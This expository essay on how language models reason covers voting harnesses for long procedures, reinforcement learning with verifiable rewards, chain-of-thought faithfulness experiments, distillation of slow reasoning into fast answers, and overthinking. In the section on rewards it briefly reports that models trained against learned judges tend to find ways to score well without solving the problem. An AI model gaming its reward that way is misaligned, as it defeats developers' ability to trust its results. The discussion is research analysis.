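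A group led by Elliot Meyerson then solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and described the method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't reason at length. They called it separately for each move and gave it only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one.

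For each move, the harness called the model repeatedly until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes. It also threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. Because every call started with a fresh context, an earlier mistake couldn't lead to later ones.

The voting is effective because a wrong answer has to win by the whole margin. Suppose that each call is right with probability p and that, in the worst case, all the wrong calls agree with each other. With a margin of k votes, the wrong answer wins with probability

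rᵏ / (1 + rᵏ), where r = (1 − p) / p.

If p is 99% and k is 3, the chance of an error is about one in a million per move, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is 34%. Raising k to 4 increases the chance of completing them to 99%, while the average number of calls per move rises only from about three to about four. A single model with 99% accuracy and no checks would have a 50% chance of making an error within 69 moves.

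The method works only if errors vary from call to call. If the model misreads a certain position every time, more votes will not correct the mistake. Someone must also divide the task into steps small enough for a single call, and here the researchers supplied both the division and the rule.

### What a failed procedure shows

A person who had to dictate all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, without paper or disks, would almost certainly lose track. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, the task exceeds human working memory. This failure wouldn't show that the person can't reason. Similarly, when a model that answers in one pass fails on a long list of swaps, the failure shows only that its fast answers have a limit, as human intuition does.

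This defence is much weaker for a reasoning model, because it can use its chain of thought as paper. It is fairer to compare the model with a patient person who knows the rule and writes down each position. Such a person would also make mistakes over a thousand moves, but most people would easily notice a large disk on top of a small one and go back to correct it. The models often failed to do this, which is the most informative part of the Apple results. It points to poor checking in the models of early 2025, a real weakness in deliberate reasoning but a more specific one than the paper's title suggests.

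Meyerson and colleagues' experiment makes it hard to blame the failures on a misunderstanding of the rule. A small model given the rule in its prompt chose the right next move from almost any of a million positions, so it can apply the rule, but it can't do so a million times in a row without help. The harness supplied that reliability, so the result is a success for the whole system and provides little evidence of how long the model could have continued by itself.

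An experimenter can separate these explanations by restarting a failed attempt from the last correct position. If the model then continues correctly, the error was a slip, but if it fails again at the same place, it probably has the wrong method or can't read that position. The river-crossing failures would be more worrying on this test than the Hanoi ones, because a model that goes wrong within a few moves has had few chances to slip.

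Programs can check each step of long procedures like these, which isn't possible in many other tasks. A simulator rejects an illegal move, and Lean rejects a proof with a gap. A legal argument may also contain forty steps that depend on one another, but no program can identify the weak ones, and a majority vote among several models won't catch a misconception they share. In such work, a model's accuracy on individual steps still limits how far it can get.

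## How models learn to reason, and how reasoning becomes fast

Programs that check proofs or puzzle solutions can also help train the models that write them. Since about 2024, developers have used such checks to teach models to write long chains of thought. Developers can also train a model to give some of the resulting answers without the reasoning, so a model may quickly do a task that its predecessor did slowly.

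### From worked examples to rewards

The first chains of thought needed only a prompt, such as a few worked examples or the words "Let's think step by step". Developers then trained models on solutions that people had written out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on how it trained its reasoning models R1-Zero and R1, gives two drawbacks of this approach: people can't write enough solutions, and a model that copies them is unlikely to find better methods of its own.

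Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems with a known answer or a set of tests, but no written solutions. For each problem, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions.
2. A program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer.
3. Each solution gets a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The software adjusts the network so that the better solutions become more probable and the worse ones less so.

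In the older method, people compared pairs of replies, and a second network learned to predict which one they would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that mathematics, programming and similar tasks don't depend on such judgements. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks partly because, over a long training run, a model tends to find ways to score well without solving the problem.

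To decide how much to reward or punish each solution, DeepSeek compared it with the others in its group. The advantage of solution i, which has reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose four solutions earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. The correct solution gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

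| Rewards in the group | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All the same | 0 | 0 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore causes a large update to the model. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, so developers need problems it solves only some of the time.

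The rule for the fourth step goes back to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rule raises the probability of outputs that received more reward than a baseline and lowers the probability of those that received less. Here the baseline is the group's mean reward. DeepSeek also limited how much one update could change a token's probability, and added a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model.

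Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more probable too. Over thousands of problems this should mostly even out, because mistakes lead to wrong answers more often than to right ones. But the reward doesn't require the steps to be valid, or even relevant.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successors

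R1-Zero is the best-known public demonstration of the method. DeepSeek started with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and gave it no examples of written reasoning before the reinforcement learning began. The model then trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students in which every answer is a whole number, the model's accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought also grew much longer, though the reward didn't depend on length. Partway through training, the model began to write "wait" far more often and then go back over its work.

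R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning, and rewarded it for sticking to one language. The language reward made R1's reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance.

DeepSeek has since gone well beyond these scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger V4 model scored 95.2% on the February 2026 problems of HMMT, another school contest. Using a lot of computation, and Lean to check the proofs, V4 also earned all 120 points on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training, so DeepSeek's account is one of the better guides to current practice.

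For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with the same group-relative method, and then merged them into one student model. The student wrote its own attempts, and more than ten teachers supplied their probabilities for each next token. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a reward for the final answer gives one number per attempt.

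### Whether training creates reasoning or draws it out

A model can earn a reward only for solutions it already writes occasionally, so training might do no more than make those solutions more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

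A model can improve on single attempts while getting worse on this measure. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but it now solves only one of the two problems in 256 attempts.

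Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did much better on single attempts, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

Base models might have reached correct answers by guessing the final number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the AIME problems that each model solved least often. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are tiny, but the programming results also suggest that the base models were not just guessing, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

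One reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 7.7% of the time, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the other groups. A group of 512 contains a success 92.3% of the time. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the group size from 16 to 512 for a small model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. The model's mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and its programming score from 52.0 to 54.2, while further training with groups of 16 achieved less. So small groups partly caused the plateau. But the gains are small, and they don't show that the model can solve problems its base model never would.

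Another reply is that sharpening existing skills can make combinations of them far more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model will solve it about 12% of the time. Training has only sharpened skills the model already had, yet few people would say the base model could solve the problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training on solvable parts lets a model build solutions that its base model did not produce.

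Experiments on such combinations give some support to this view. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training, and expressions with new structures.

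However, models may need to see some examples of combined skills before they can learn to combine skills themselves. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models progress from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if they had first seen some two-part examples. Models that had only learned each skill separately didn't improve at all. Another team had reported the opposite, so the result probably depends on the details of the set-up.

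In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into a handful of types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that makes the model produce such sentences. They then let the base model write the solutions and used the reasoning model only to decide when to push the base model's activity in one of these directions.

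The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained purely by reinforcement learning, and about 11% when it was trained to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained by imitation stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts the models were given.

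*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, autumn 2026) shows how few decisions can be involved. In the experiment, a small base model and its trained counterpart ran side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, except that the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' preferences differed.

| Method | Accuracy on single attempts |
|---|---|
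| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A single word at the start, "Alright", gave a third of the improvement, presumably because it tends to begin careful, long-winded solutions in the training data. When the experimenters used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choice of tokens. But changing 4% of the tokens can alter a much larger share of a solution, since the base model continues from each of them. The mixed solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

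*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the training's effect was on how the model formatted its answers, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

For models of this size on this kind of problem, the evidence mostly suggests that training draws out abilities the base model already has rather than creating new ones. This is still valuable, because knowing when to check a result or try another approach is a large part of reasoning well. It is unclear how far the finding extends, since these studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short training runs. Proofs like those AI systems found in 2026 have so many dependent steps that a base model would almost never write one by chance,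 so it makes no practical difference whether it could do so very rarely or not at all.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Reinforcement learning rewards the answer and ignores the steps, so a model could write out steps that its answer doesn't depend on. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make a model's answer depend on its reasoning. Experimenters test for this dependence by altering a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

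The bluntest method is to delete the whole chain. When He and colleagues did this to open reasoning models on AIME and a second set of contest problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Scrambling the tokens lowered accuracy just as much, but shuffling the sentences didn't lower it at all. Sentence order may still matter while the model is writing the chain. Once the chain is complete, though, the model needs only one more pass to read off the answer, and it can find the right sentence wherever it is.

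Subtler changes are harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or altering a single step rarely matters, but chains of thought often repeat themselves, so the model can usually recover the missing result from another step. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model reading a finished chain tends to follow any explicit statement of the answer in it. If an experimenter changes a 7 to an 8 in the middle but leaves "the answer is 56" at the end, the model will probably answer 56, even if it originally used the 7 to get 56.

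An unchanged answer can also mean that the model corrected the planted mistake. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models rewarded for changing their answers after a planted mistake explored less and corrected themselves less. When the tampering instead consisted of cutting off part of the chain, the models learned to write shorter, less informative chains, which made their answers more of a guess and therefore easier to change.

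The effect of tampering with a chain of thought also depends on where it happens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each chain after which the model's answer no longer changed. Altering numbers before this point did far more damage than altering them afterwards. Many of the later steps read like careful rechecking but had hardly any influence on the answer. So one chain can contain both steps that shape the answer and steps that barely affect it, and the two may look much the same to a reader.

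In a more radical test, Kambhampati's group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). Before each path, the models wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Researchers can check such a trace line by line, unlike a chain of thought in English. The group trained some models on correct traces and others on traces swapped between mazes, which were well formed but unrelated to the maze they were paired with.

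| Training data | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped traces and paths | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet did as well as the others or better. Reinforcement learning then improved the cave-maze model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, argues against reading such text as a record of thought or treating its length as a measure of effort.

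*State over Tokens* (2025) offers an interpretation of these results in which the tokens are still useful. Only the text carries over from one pass to the next in a form that can restart the calculation, so the tokens have to hold the state of whatever the model is working out. They may hold it in a way that an English reader, or a program that checks A* traces, would not expect. The models trained on swapped traces might have used their invalid traces as a private notation, or they might only have gained some extra parallel computation, as models do from filler. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could replace a model's trace, just before it gives the path, with one it wrote for another maze.

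A maze model with a vocabulary of 944 tokens also differs greatly from a model trained on human writing. Valmeekam and colleagues partly answered this objection by fine-tuning a language model with 8 billion parameters, which gave largely similar results. Still, the deletion experiments by He and colleagues show that reasoning models depend heavily on their chains of thought in contest mathematics. The maze results undermine the assumption that a reader can tell from the text how the model uses it.

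### How search trains intuition in games

People turn slow reasoning into intuition through practice. Game programs are the clearest machine example, because their designers have long kept the fast and slow parts separate. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the classic design, which Alan Turing proposed for chess in the early 1950s. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each position. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, combined search with neural networks.

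In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber trained a fast neural network to imitate a slower search. They called the method expert iteration and took the comparison with fast and slow thinking from Kahneman. The network suggests moves for a given position. The search then follows the most promising ones many moves ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network learns to predict what the search chose, which improves its suggestions, and the next search uses them to find still stronger moves. In the board game Hex, a program trained this way from scratch beat a former computer champion.

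AlphaGo Zero learned Go by much the same loop, starting from random play and using no human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported its Elo ratings with and without search in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). A 400-point lead in Elo means the stronger player is favoured to win by about ten to one.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
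| The version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, with search | 3,739 |
| The version that beat the European champion in 2015, with search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Slow search therefore still added a great deal of strength after training. But even without search, the 2017 network came within 89 points of DeepMind's 2015 program, which used search and had beaten a professional 5–0. By the same rating formula, the network should win more than a third of games between them.

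Researchers got a similar result in chess, with a different teacher. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search, to evaluate the moves in 10 million games. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 15 billion of these evaluations. The network scored each legal move without looking at any replies, then played the highest-scoring one. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

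Against other programs its rating was only 2,299, perhaps because programs exploit tactical mistakes that people miss in fast games. The network's input was also limited to the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and turn a won game into a draw. But it can't have reached this level by memorising Stockfish's answers, because most positions in a new game will never have occurred in training.

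### Direct answers from language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards resembles expert iteration, with repeated attempts and a checker in place of the search. A group of 16 attempts often contains a better solution than the first one, and training makes the first attempt more like the best of the group. There is still much room for improvement. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the trained models' accuracy on single attempts was more than 40 points below the share of problems their base models could solve in 256 attempts. The improved model usually still writes out its reasoning, so developers have to remove the reasoning to get a fast answer.

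In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried the simplest way to make slow reasoning fast. They had a model answer each question several times by a slow method and kept the answer only if enough of the attempts agreed. They then trained the model to give that answer directly, without the intermediate text. Because they selected answers by agreement, they didn't need people to supply correct ones.

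On the task of joining the last letters of several words, the model scored 30% when it answered directly, 44.5% when it first rewrote the question in its own words, and 98% after distillation, without any rewriting. The student probably beat its teacher because the vote had removed most of the teacher's mistakes. On school-level mathematics problems, the model solved more than half with a chain of thought but only about 7% after distillation, no more than when it had answered directly before distillation.

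This difference fits the limits on a single pass. Rewriting a question mostly helps a model settle on the right interpretation, which it can learn to do in one pass. A word problem needs several results in sequence, and the network has to fit all of those steps into its layers. He and colleagues prove that for some tasks, such as tracking five objects through a long list of swaps, no training can make a single pass sufficient if the conjecture about circuits from the previous part is true. They also prove that no fixed-depth computation can produce a good imitation of a successful chain for such a task, so a model can't avoid the sequential steps by writing the whole chain at once.

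"Distillation" can also mean training a student to write the teacher's chains of thought, as with DeepSeek's smaller R1 models. This makes the student better at slow reasoning, but not necessarily faster. V4 learns reasoning from its merged specialists in this way, but it also has a mode in which it replies without thinking first.

In that mode, the larger V4 model solved 73.6% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 80.6% at its highest effort. On HMMT it scored 31.7%, compared with 95.2%. The prompts for the mathematics problems asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the visible replies contained some working, and the score without it would presumably be lower. In the programming test, the model also used its tools over many rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems without writing any steps, which is better evidence that models can now quickly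 do some mathematics that people do slowly. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show how much of that ability came from distillation.

### What this means for the one-second forecasts

Ng's rule and Sutskever's argument about slow neurons both start from what people do quickly. If machines could learn only from examples of human intuition, their fast answers would cover roughly the same tasks, plus whatever wider reading adds. Distillation removes this limit because a developer can spend hours of computing on a problem, then use the answer to train a network that needs a fraction of a second. The set of fast tasks can therefore keep growing as long as slow reasoning produces better answers than the network's first guesses.

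Fast judgement will grow unevenly across tasks. Choosing a chess move or spotting a familiar kind of programming error suits distillation, because a network can learn cues that point to the answer and a program can produce millions of examples. Long sequential calculations are unsuited to it because they need more successive steps than the network has layers. Where nobody can check the slow answers, training may teach the network to make the same mistakes faster, and a vote like the one Yu and colleagues used won't remove mistakes that most attempts share.

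Steven Byrnes objects that Ed Witten's one-second answers about string theory rest on years of work. In expert iteration, too, slow reasoning comes first and quick answers come later. AlphaGo Zero's network trained for 40 days, on about 29 million games against itself. But the rules of Go give every game a clear result to learn from. Someone who spends a month working on a strange new kind of lidar gets hardly any such results, yet still comes away with better intuitions. A language model that did the same work would keep its conclusions only in its text until a developer trained it on them.

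## Rejecting a wrong first answer and deciding how long to think

As a model's fast answers improve, it can stop at the first one more often, but it still needs a way to tell which first answers to trust. Psychologists attribute this ability in people to System 2. It includes noticing that a first idea is doubtful, holding it back while thinking more slowly, and judging when to stop. People who never doubt their first ideas will rarely reason carefully, even if they are good at it.

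### The bat and the ball

In 2005 Shane Frederick published the best-known test of this ability, the Cognitive Reflection Test. It has three questions, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents is tempting because $1.10 splits so neatly into $1 and 10 cents. But if the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

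x + (x + 1) = 1.10, which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents. Checking the tempting answer is easier than solving the equation, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. Most adults who answer 10 cents could have caught the mistake but didn't check. But the test also measures skill with numbers, and De Neys's review suggests that many people who answer such questions correctly had the right answer from the start. By some estimates, about half of the participants in such studies have seen the test before.

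Language models have almost certainly seen it too, so Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new questions for *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, 50 modelled on each of the original three. They used these to compare ten OpenAI models with 455 people. In one question, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave on day 60, and the task is to say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is day 30, but the correct answer is day 59.

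| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Models older or smaller than these mostly gave answers that made little sense. As models improved, they began to give the tempting wrong answer, which the ChatGPT models then largely avoided.

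The ChatGPT models wrote out some reasoning in most of their replies. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% to 88%. Most of the improvement was therefore in the models' intuition. GPT-3 could acquire a similar intuition from examples. With 30 solved bat-and-ball-type problems in its prompt, its accuracy on such problems rose from 0% to 78%.

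All problems of this type can be solved by subtracting the stated difference from the total and halving the result. A model that has learned this method can answer 5 cents without having to reject 10 cents. Changing the story and the numbers keeps a model from reciting a remembered answer, but it can still apply the method.

### Riddles with the trick removed

A stronger test changes a familiar puzzle so that the remembered answer is wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 people answered six items each.

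| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of the cases where models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick. To see how much the models relied on memory, the experimenters gave them the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

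One could defend the models by saying that a person who misquotes a riddle usually wants the usual answer. Some of the altered items are also odd questions, such as what to call a fly with wings. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a similar defence, that text which looks like a riddle nearly always contains a trick, but they reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular text contains one.

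The more serious limitation is that the experimenters tested every model with its thinking mode off and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The experiments therefore tested intuition and don't show whether longer reasoning would have caught the errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which altered 25 classic puzzles, partly answers that question. Models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse on the variants. Prompting them to think helped, but they still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

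A trick question can mislead a model even if it has no famous answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested models on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car cleaned. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but people usually walk such short distances. The experimenters compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly after the question, so the models had no chance to reason first. Six of seven models preferred walking however the experimenters phrased the question.

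The experimenters also varied the distance. As it grew, the models' preference for walking fell along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, only shifted towards driving. The need to bring the car should have led the models to choose driving at every distance, but they treated it as one consideration to weigh against a short walk.

Stating the goal first seems to help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model was never right when given only the question, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before answering. This small study covered only one question and one model. Merely sounding thoughtful doesn't help. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), one chatbot called the question "trickier than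 it sounds" and then recommended walking.

Newer models have not completely stopped making this kind of mistake, which accounted for 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

### Whether models spend effort where people do

After rejecting a first answer, a thinker must also judge how much more thought to give the problem. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared how much thought people and reasoning models give to problems in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025. Both groups worked on seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relations between objects, intuitive reasoning, and ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The researchers timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens, according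 to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

The models reasoned longer on problems that took people longer. For DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation averaged 0.57 within a single kind of problem and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the study's correlations with average response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

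The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, ranging from quick sums to ARC puzzles, and most sensible measures of difficulty would put those in roughly the right order. The 0.57 correlation is more informative. Squaring it gives 0.32, so the length of the model's reasoning accounts for about a third of the variation in human response times within a typical kind of problem.

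Question length could explain part of such a correlation, since longer questions take people more time to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems that ask for the best of several explanations. Longer questions did take people more time, with a correlation of 0.67, but human time was still clearly related to how much OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reasoned after the researchers adjusted for length.

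Critics also pointed out that two systems can find the same problems hard for unrelated reasons. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this. They maintain that the match between the time people take and the number of tokens models use is a real pattern, but they don't infer from it that people and models use the same method.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem and found a difference that these correlations do not show. On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Many of the people who failed seem to have given up early. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, the median person changed the grid only 16 times, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models kept writing when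 they failed, and used words like "wait" and "actually" more often than when they succeeded.

Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models rather than good and bad attempts by the same model. On the relational problems, the direction of the models' result also depended on how Wang set up the comparison. Still, the ARC finding makes sense given how developers train these models. Giving up saves a person time and effort, but if a model's reward depends only on its final answer, training doesn't encourage it to stop early.

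### Too much thinking and too little

Overthinking means writing reasoning that doesn't improve the answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) takes questions that a model answers correctly with thinking switched off and measures how much more the model writes with thinking switched on. On simple reasoning tasks, thinking improved accuracy mainly in models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters and did almost nothing for larger ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often checks its work several more times after finding the right answer. Critics of the cost-of-thinking study noted that a model may reason at length even about 2 + 2.

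Some models reason longer about an easy problem than about a harder one. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a remedy that uses two small tasks and a third that combines them. The combined task should take about as much reasoning as the two small ones together, so the researchers trained models on the solutions that came closest to this. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the mismatch fell by 40.5%, and accuracy rose on all six benchmarks tested.

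Underthinking is the opposite of overthinking: a model stops too soon or jumps between approaches without finishing any of them. It might set up the right equation for a geometry problem, write that another method could be easier, and never return to it. The same model can overthink easy problems and underthink hard ones, so a single limit on reasoning length can't correct both. A tight limit reduces wasted reasoning on easy problems but makes the failures on hard ones worse.

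More thinking seems to make models worse at questions about what other people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of such questions. The hardest set, HiToM, contains questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dana will look, in stories where some characters lie. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on it at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 48.1% with no limit on its thinking and 70.6% when the experimenters cut off its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

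A limit on reply length may be a simpler explanation for some of these results. Gong and colleagues capped replies at 2,048 tokens where they could, which is about 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may have been cut off before reaching an answer. In that case, cutting Qwen's thinking short would have helped mainly by leaving room for an answer. If the limit also applied to o3, higher effort would have used up more of the available tokens. On the two easier sets, o3's effort setting made almost no difference. The results show that extra thinking often fails to help on these questions, but they are weaker evidence that it makes a model's judgement worse.

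### Training a model to choose its effort

Developers can reward a model for being brief as well as right, but a flat penalty on length teaches it to cut corners on hard problems. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, make the penalty depend on difficulty. Before each round of training, a reference model tries every problem several times. Its success rate, scaled by 0.9, gives a measure of easiness α, and the average length of its attempts gives a typical length τ. The new model then gets the reward

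r = V × (1 + λδ) − α,

where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, δ sets the size of the bonus for brevity, and λ is the share of that bonus the model receives. An answer without thinking gets the full bonus, so λ = 1. An answer with T tokens gets

λ = e^(−Tα/τ).

For example, α is about 0.9 for an easy problem that the reference model always solves and about 0.09 for a hard problem that it solves one time in ten.

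| Correct answer | Share of bonus, easy problem | Share of bonus, hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 100% | 100% |
| With thinking, typical length | 41% | 91% |
| With thinking, twice the typical length | 17% | 84% |

Long reasoning therefore removes most of the bonus on an easy problem but little of it on a hard one. A wrong answer gets no bonus, however short it is. During training, the software starts half of the attempts in thinking mode and half in non-thinking mode, so that the model gets practice in both and doesn't settle too early on always thinking.

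The trained model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, used its thinking mode on about 20% of the easiest problems in a standard mathematics test and on more than 70% of the hardest. It wrote an average of 619 tokens on the easiest problems, compared with 1,199 for the model it started from. On the 2024 AIME, the chance of at least one right answer in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, with 27.9% fewer tokens.

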